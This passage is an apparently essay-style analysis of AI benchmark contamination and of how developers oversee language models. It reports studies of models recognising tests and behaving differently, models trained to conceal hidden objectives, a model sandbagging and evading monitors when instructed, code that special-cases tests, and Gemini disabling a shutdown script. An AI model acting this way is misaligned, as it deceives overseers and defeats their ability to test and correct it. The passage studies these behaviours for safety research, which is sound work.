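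The evidence from Kaggle is similar. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) warns that competitors can easily overfit the public leaderboard. Its examples are the competitions where the two scores differed most, so the warning is compatible with the earlier finding.

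Small test sets are more vulnerable to reuse. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organizers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk. If 10,000 independent programs each had a 50 percent chance of solving each task, the luckiest would score about 69 percent. The real programs were surely less independent, but even a fraction of this inflation could decide a prize.

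These studies of reuse are now dated. The image networks that Recht tested come from 2018 or earlier and learned from a training set kept separate from the test pictures. Companies train current language models on enormous amounts of public text and code, which may include the test questions and their answers.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of real problems that programmers reported in 12 public Python software projects. A model gets the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write its own repair. Hidden tests, which are small programs, then check whether the repaired code behaves correctly. Some fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, while others check that nothing else has broken.

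OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three per problem, and in August 2024 published the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, 27.6 percent of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

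In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test checked for a function named "get_annotation", a name the problem description never gave, so a repair that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked behavior that the description had not specified. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked that fault and two others.

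These percentages apply to problems the auditors chose because a model had trouble with them. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied the 59.4 percent to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 percent of the full set, though the other 362 problems were not audited and may have faults too. If no one could solve the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

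Some models seemed to know details that the problem descriptions did not give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the setting. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5.2 could reproduce one official fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a third fix when told only the problem's ID number.

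This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the problems, but weaker evidence of how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published striking examples but not the share of problems each model had memorized. It reported that models did better on problems they had been trained on, but did not say how much better.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the company Scale had designed to keep its answers out of training data. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the public problems come from projects with strong "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. Scale thought companies were therefore unlikely to have trained their proprietary models on it. Other problems come from startups' private code. The top models solved about 23 percent of the public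 problems at first, and eight months later the best solved 80.3 percent.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4 percent of the public problems. Software engineers also reviewed the 286, five to each problem, and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1 percent of the public problems. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

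A top score of 80.3 percent means about 587 of the 731 problems were solved, but by the lower count of broken problems, only 531 were sound. The best model must have passed at least 56 broken problems, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some tests were so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. In other cases the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or already known it. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models copied the correct repair from the project's record of changes.

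OpenAI estimated all these shares of faulty problems itself, and it sells models that compete on both benchmarks. The Decoder suggested that the company might have a strategic reason to discredit a contaminated test that made its rivals look good. OpenAI also stood to gain from the end of SWE-bench Pro. When Artificial Analysis replaced that test, OpenAI's coding agent rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's index and passed one of Anthropic's. But OpenAI was criticizing one benchmark it had created and another it had publicly endorsed, and anyone can check the faulty tests it published. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. There is good evidence of serious faults, but the exact percentages need an independent count.

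### Reuse, leakage and faulty scoring

Test-set reuse, leaked answers and faulty scoring can all make a benchmark score misleading, but they need different remedies. Reuse inflates a score because people use it to choose among models. A larger test set reduces the inflation, and a fresh one of the same kind removes it. Leakage happens when the answers get into the training data, and it can inflate a score even if the developers test the model only once. A larger test set doesn't help if the additional answers have leaked too. Faulty scoring gives wrong results even on a new, secret test, and they may be too low or too high.

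Hoadley foresaw the problem of reuse. His data offered some reassurance, since he had picked his Fat Scorecard partly by its results on one test sample, and it also did well on three later ones. He did not discuss leakage, which was easier to rule out in credit scoring. The bank recorded the inputs before the outcomes occurred, and an analyst knew which customers were in the training file, whereas no one at an AI company can read all the text in a modern training set.

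He only partly foresaw faulty scoring. He worried that analysts would minimize the error rate when the client wanted to save money, but he trusted the recorded outcomes. That was reasonable, because whether a customer fell behind on her payments is a matter of fact. Coding benchmarks, however, score a solution with a test that somebody wrote, usually to check one particular repair. ImageNet was in between, since its labels were mostly right but the workers' choices determined how hard it was.

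Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that no one should publish a coding leaderboard without audit results, a list of any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leakage, and a second score on a cleaner set of problems. OpenAI favors having experts write problems in private and trained people grade the answers, which it admits is expensive. The two proposals are hard to combine because outsiders can't audit problems they aren't allowed to see. Neither would be enough for a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently.

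## Overseeing language models: testing behaviour or inspecting the inside

Companies now let language models run code, send messages and change files without a person checking each step, so someone has to decide whether a model is safe to use this way. They could base the decision on the model's test results, which Breiman took as the measure of a good model, or on an understanding of how it works inside.

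Breiman treated nature as a black box, and his own models were black boxes too, but he examined them mainly to learn about nature. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the trained network for its own sake, much as biologists study an organism. The comparison is reasonable because nobody designs the inside of a network. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei compares training a network to growing a plant, since people set the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, which has made this research a central part of its work.

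These researchers can read every number in a network, rerun it on the same input, and change one part to see what happens. Breiman could not do such experiments. For example, he could not rerun a smoggy day in Los Angeles with different weather.

But the numbers are hard to interpret, because most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. One common tool, the *sparse autoencoder*, approximates the network's internal numbers at some point, its *activations* h, by a sum:

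h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern called a *feature*, and for any one input nearly all of the a's are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that give it a large a. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. When the company's researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced a few short chains of features. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas becomes active before the model produces "Austin".

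A sparse autoencoder is itself a model fitted to data, so Breiman's warning about data models applies to it. Conclusions drawn from its features are true of the network only to the extent that those features describe the network correctly.

### When outcomes are enough

In *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, the statisticians Rodu and Baiocchi (2020) propose a rule for when an algorithm's record of good predictions is sufficient. They use the term *outcome reasoning* for judging an algorithm only by comparing its predictions with what happened. The alternative, *model reasoning*, is checking whether the algorithm connects inputs with outcomes in a way that fits what people already know, such as that taller people tend to weigh more. In *Reasoning Using Data*, Baiocchi and Rodu (2021) argue that Breiman was describing the rise of outcome reasoning, though he does not seem to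 have fully realized it.

Outcome reasoning suits prediction contests because failure there costs very little. The analyst adjusts the program and tries again. But winning a contest only shows that an algorithm did best on data that already exist. Rodu and Baiocchi therefore ask whether the real problem meets four conditions:

- *Measurement*: people can compare the predictions with actual outcomes on new cases.
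- *Adaptability*: they can correct the algorithm soon enough for the correction to be useful.
- *Resilience*: they can tolerate the errors that accumulate in the meantime.
- *Agnosis*: they can accept an algorithm that may contradict their beliefs about the problem, including their moral beliefs.

If a problem fails any of these, they want model reasoning before anyone puts the algorithm to use.

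Efron's example of a task where prediction is enough is a machine that reads handwritten addresses, and it meets all four. Clerks can read a sample of envelopes and count the mistakes. Handwriting changes slowly, so engineers have time to retrain the machine. A misread address usually means a late letter. Hardly anyone has beliefs about which pen strokes the machine should rely on.

A general-purpose AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, has trouble meeting each condition. A user can check that a program the agent wrote runs, but may not notice that it has a security hole or that the agent copied a password file while writing it. Developers can retrain the model, but retraining does not recover leaked data, and a new version with the same test scores may behave differently in unfamiliar situations. Whether people can tolerate the agent's errors depends on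 the task, since deleting a customer database does far more harm than sending a clumsy email. Agnosis fails whenever people care about an agent's reasons. An agent that keeps to its limits only when it detects a test can have the same test record as one that always keeps to them, but few employers would find both equally acceptable.

The answer also depends on who is asking. Rodu and Baiocchi describe an automated system that decides whether people with mild symptoms should seek further help. A hospital administrator can follow many patients and improve the system. A patient gets one prediction in place of a diagnosis, and any improvements come too late for her. An AI developer that tracks average results over millions of conversations is in the administrator's position, while the company whose files the agent deleted is in the patient's.

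The conditions can also be partly met. The Pew Research Center wanted to find which of 44,792 Facebook posts by members of Congress concerned sexual assault. Its researchers labeled about 500 by hand, trained a program to classify the rest, and spot-checked a few results. Rodu and Baiocchi think this was acceptable because a mistake would have done little harm. As the possible harm grows, people have to check more of the outcomes, and in the extreme case all of them.

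AI companies have begun to check their models more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its model GPT-6 Astra, reports that the company now monitors for misbehavior whenever outside users run Astra with tools, and that this takes significant computing power. Monitoring helps measure misbehavior, but people also need a reason to trust the monitor.

Read strictly, the rule forbids most uses of AI agents, because nobody can yet do model reasoning about a whole language model. Rodu and Baiocchi defend the demand for understanding by comparing it with drug approval, where they say regulators want a detailed hypothesis about how a drug works as well as a successful trial. This probably overstates what medicine requires, since doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without an agreed explanation of how it works. But a language model, unlike a pill, may act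 differently because it is being tested. Patients may too, which is why researchers usually avoid telling them who got the placebo, and tests of language models may need similar precautions.

### Tests that a model can recognize

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) separates this ability from a model's tendency to consider, unprompted, whether it is being tested and to act on the answer. This tendency is harder to measure than the ability.

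Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 8 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 95 percent of tests and always follows the rules in those. The tests will show violations in only 0.08 × 0.05, or 0.4 percent, of cases. A larger test set will measure the 0.4 percent more precisely but won't bring it closer to 8 percent. A fresh test set avoids the inflated scores caused by reuse, but it won't fix this problem if the agent recognizes the new tests.

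Models have become fairly good at recognizing tests. Needham and colleagues had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The highest AUC (guessing would give 0.5) was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. A later benchmark, *EvalDetectBench*, found that such results depend on how researchers word the question for each model and on which model generated the transcripts.

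A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. An auditor who only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have thought the newer model recognized fewer tests.

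Activations can provide evidence that transcripts lack. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as inputs, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The AUC at the best layer was above 0.7 in all six models tested, which is well short of perfect. A probe can also pick up a difference in wording that the network never uses, so the result shows that the information is present but not that the network acts on it.

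Experiments that change a model are better evidence of that. In 2025 Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed passages about being tested in models' written reasoning, and this changed how often the models took covert actions. Anthropic altered the activations instead, in a case that Google DeepMind's interpretability team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior at all on Anthropic's existing tests, an unexpected improvement on earlier models. Anthropic's researchers used a method called *steering* to see whether the model was merely recognizing the tests. In its usual form, steering works like this:

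v = average h on test-like prompts − average h on ordinary prompts

h′ = h − cv

Subtracting a multiple of the vector v makes the activations look more like those for ordinary use. With this adjustment, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8 percent of the tests. DeepMind's team says the adjustment only partly fixed the problem, so the rate in real use may not be 8 percent.

### An audit of 56 models

Auditors can also look for a hidden fault directly. Researchers can test whether auditors would succeed by giving them models with faults the researchers already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected a hidden objective in a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues. Amodei, apparently describing the same exercise, writes that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools.

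Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 percent. The exercise therefore showed that an audit can work, but not how often, and four teams are too few to rank the methods. The same people also could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a language model, which can begin each audit with no memory of earlier audits. The 14 hidden behaviors they chose included flattering every user, subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

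The researchers trained each behavior into Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, in two ways. Some versions learned from 3,000 conversations that displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behavior had appeared. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder concealment training used example answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter training also penalized answers that revealed the behavior. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of instilling them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

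The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under audit and, in most runs, use one additional tool. At the end it had to offer ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

Some tools were *black-box*, meaning they used only the model's inputs and outputs. With these, the auditor could force the first words of a reply, make the model write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text. In some versions, a helper model wrote many varied inputs for these tools. *White-box* tools used the model's activations. They included sparse autoencoders, steering, and *activation oracles* (language models trained to describe activations in words). The table shows the percentage of audits that found the hidden behavior with various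 tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Text continuation, with helper | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with helper | 53.2 |
| Forced first words, with helper | 51.6 |
| The same three tools without helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Saved transcripts from an automatic tester, Petri | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |

The helper made the difference largely because the auditor used the tools badly on its own. The auditor never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often picked words the model would probably have produced anyway.

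The white-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. On models with the stricter concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the stricter training, where the average success rate was 22.2 percent and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone.

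One of the clearer successes for interpretability involved a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. Using chat alone, the auditor found the bias in one of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the auditor followed that lead to find the bias in eight runs. The auditor succeeded more often using activation oracles (14 runs) or either of two black-box tools with helpers (15 runs each). Another model wrote code that recognized specific test cases instead of solving the problem. Its features clearly pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behavior.

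This is much better evidence about methods than the results of four teams, but the 896 runs cover only 14 examples of hidden behavior. The 16 runs repeat the same audit on the same model, so they show how reliably the auditor finds that behavior, not how well it would find others. Every model also had something to find, so the experiment does not show how often the auditor would report a problem in a harmless model. An auditor with ten guesses can also succeed even if nine are wrong.

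Hoadley's worry about peeking at the test sample applies here too. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, including the one with the bias against regulation, and at least some of those 12 count in the published results. But overfitting can't explain all of the results. The team used none of the document-trained models with the stricter concealment for development, and text continuation with a helper still found the behavior in 82.6 percent of runs on those models.

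It is also unclear how closely these models resemble one that acquires a fault by accident. Earlier work found that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a network's activations, so a more diffuse fault could be harder to find. On the other hand, the auditor, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might find more with the same tools.

### Stated reasoning as an explanation

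Reading what a model writes about its reasoning takes less work than examining its activations. Many current models produce a *chain of thought*, a series of written steps, before they answer. The model's answer depends on the text it has already produced, so these steps are part of the computation, unlike the decision trees that a money manager showed his clients. But the steps can still leave out whatever determined the answer.

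Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model each question twice, the second time with a cue, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the questions on which the model switched to the cued answer. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the cue had changed the answer. Repeating the cue alone did not count. The table gives the percentage of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledged the cue's effect. Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 are *reasoning models*, trained to solve problems through a chain of thought. The last column shows the best result from any model without this training.

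| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| Black square next to the right answer in earlier examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| Long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The reasoning models disclosed far more than the others. DeepSeek-R1's non-reasoning counterpart acknowledged the professor's influence only 7 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 itself still omitted it in about four cases out of ten. When a user asked "Are you sure?", disclosure was near zero for every model.

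Some of the missing disclosures may not be failures, because the cue did not cause every switch. Models changed roughly 10 to 30 percent of their answers when a cue was present, but they also changed 1 to 5 percent for no particular reason. Chua and Evans also note that their tasks were artificial and tested only one aspect of faithfulness.

They suggest that ordinary models mention a cue's influence less often because their training rewarded reasoning that looked good to a judge, while DeepSeek-R1's training mainly rewarded correct final answers. To check this, they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, and it gave higher scores to those that did not mention the cue's influence. The evidence is indirect because they had no access to the scoring models that companies used. If they are right, training a model to give explanations that people like can make those explanations less accurate.

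Other tests also give mixed results. In one, researchers ask a model two contradictory questions and check whether it defends the same answer to both with different arguments. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning models generally do better than others but are still not entirely faithful. Researchers can also cut a chain of thought short or insert a mistake to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is whether the written reasoning contains what a monitor needs. A model can score well on faithfulness and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits a key factor.

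OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during assigned sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, so it thought the risk might be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

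OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the system card, the longer document that accompanied the release, reports a decline on the company's standard monitorability tests. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* quotes that passage, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

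The decline also makes some favorable results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI's internal monitoring covers both chains of thought and actions. If the simulation relied on both, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its chain of thought reveals less. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought.

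A change in design could make written reasoning even less useful. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly, so a model can do more computation without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

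### The case for looking inside

Amodei argues that a model's behavior is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive. He compares testing a model for deception by interacting with it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. He wants the equivalent of an MRI scan that would detect a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers could scan a model, retrain it, and scan it again. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", though Amodei himself bet that a reliable scan would arrive within five to ten years.

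The AuditBench results fall well short of that goal. Even the best tool missed the hidden behavior in 42 percent of runs, and it did not use the activations.

Skeptics doubt that researchers will ever fully understand a large network. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team and helped found the field, has come to share much of this doubt. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, writes that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. In late 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge its methods by their usefulness on specific tasks. A longtime skeptic replied that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable" and that the earlier approach had dominated the field for too long.

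The change grew partly out of the team's disappointing work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team had measured progress by how closely a small number of features could reproduce the activations, but nobody knew what a given score meant for understanding the network. The measure shared a weakness with the goodness-of-fit tests Breiman criticized, because it showed how well a description matched the numbers but not whether people could rely on conclusions drawn from it.

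The team learned more from a prediction that failed. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but the classifier mostly did not. Simple steering also did at least as well as autoencoders in the Sonnet 4.5 case. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) used that case to argue for tying research to measurable tasks. Nanda's team still thinks autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody was looking for, but less useful when researchers already know what they want to study.

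Some researchers think this standard is too narrow. One reply to DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that asking for research to be useful within ten years discourages important science. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparing interpretability with black-box methods that need fewer resources favours whatever raises a score and neglects understanding. DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It suggests exploring freely for a limited time and then using the result to predict something.

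This would not exclude research aimed purely at understanding, because an explanation can also make predictions. DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving math problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The model could have been resisting human control, but its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. If so, a clearer instruction should remove the behavior. The researchers added a statement that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. Because a chain of thought can be misleading, this experiment was better evidence for the explanation than the chain of thought alone.

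Interpretability researchers are thus beginning to validate their claims by prediction, as Breiman wanted, but many of their predictions concern what happens when someone changes the model or its instructions, which an ordinary test set can't check. Steering experiments can test such predictions, but they can also mislead. In AuditBench, steering models toward honesty often made them report faults they did not have, which led the auditor to investigate problems that weren't there. Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness might similarly have caused some of the 8 percent misbehavior rate that it seemed to reveal. Anthropic could check this by comparing that rate with the model's record in real use, if someone can measure misbehavior there.
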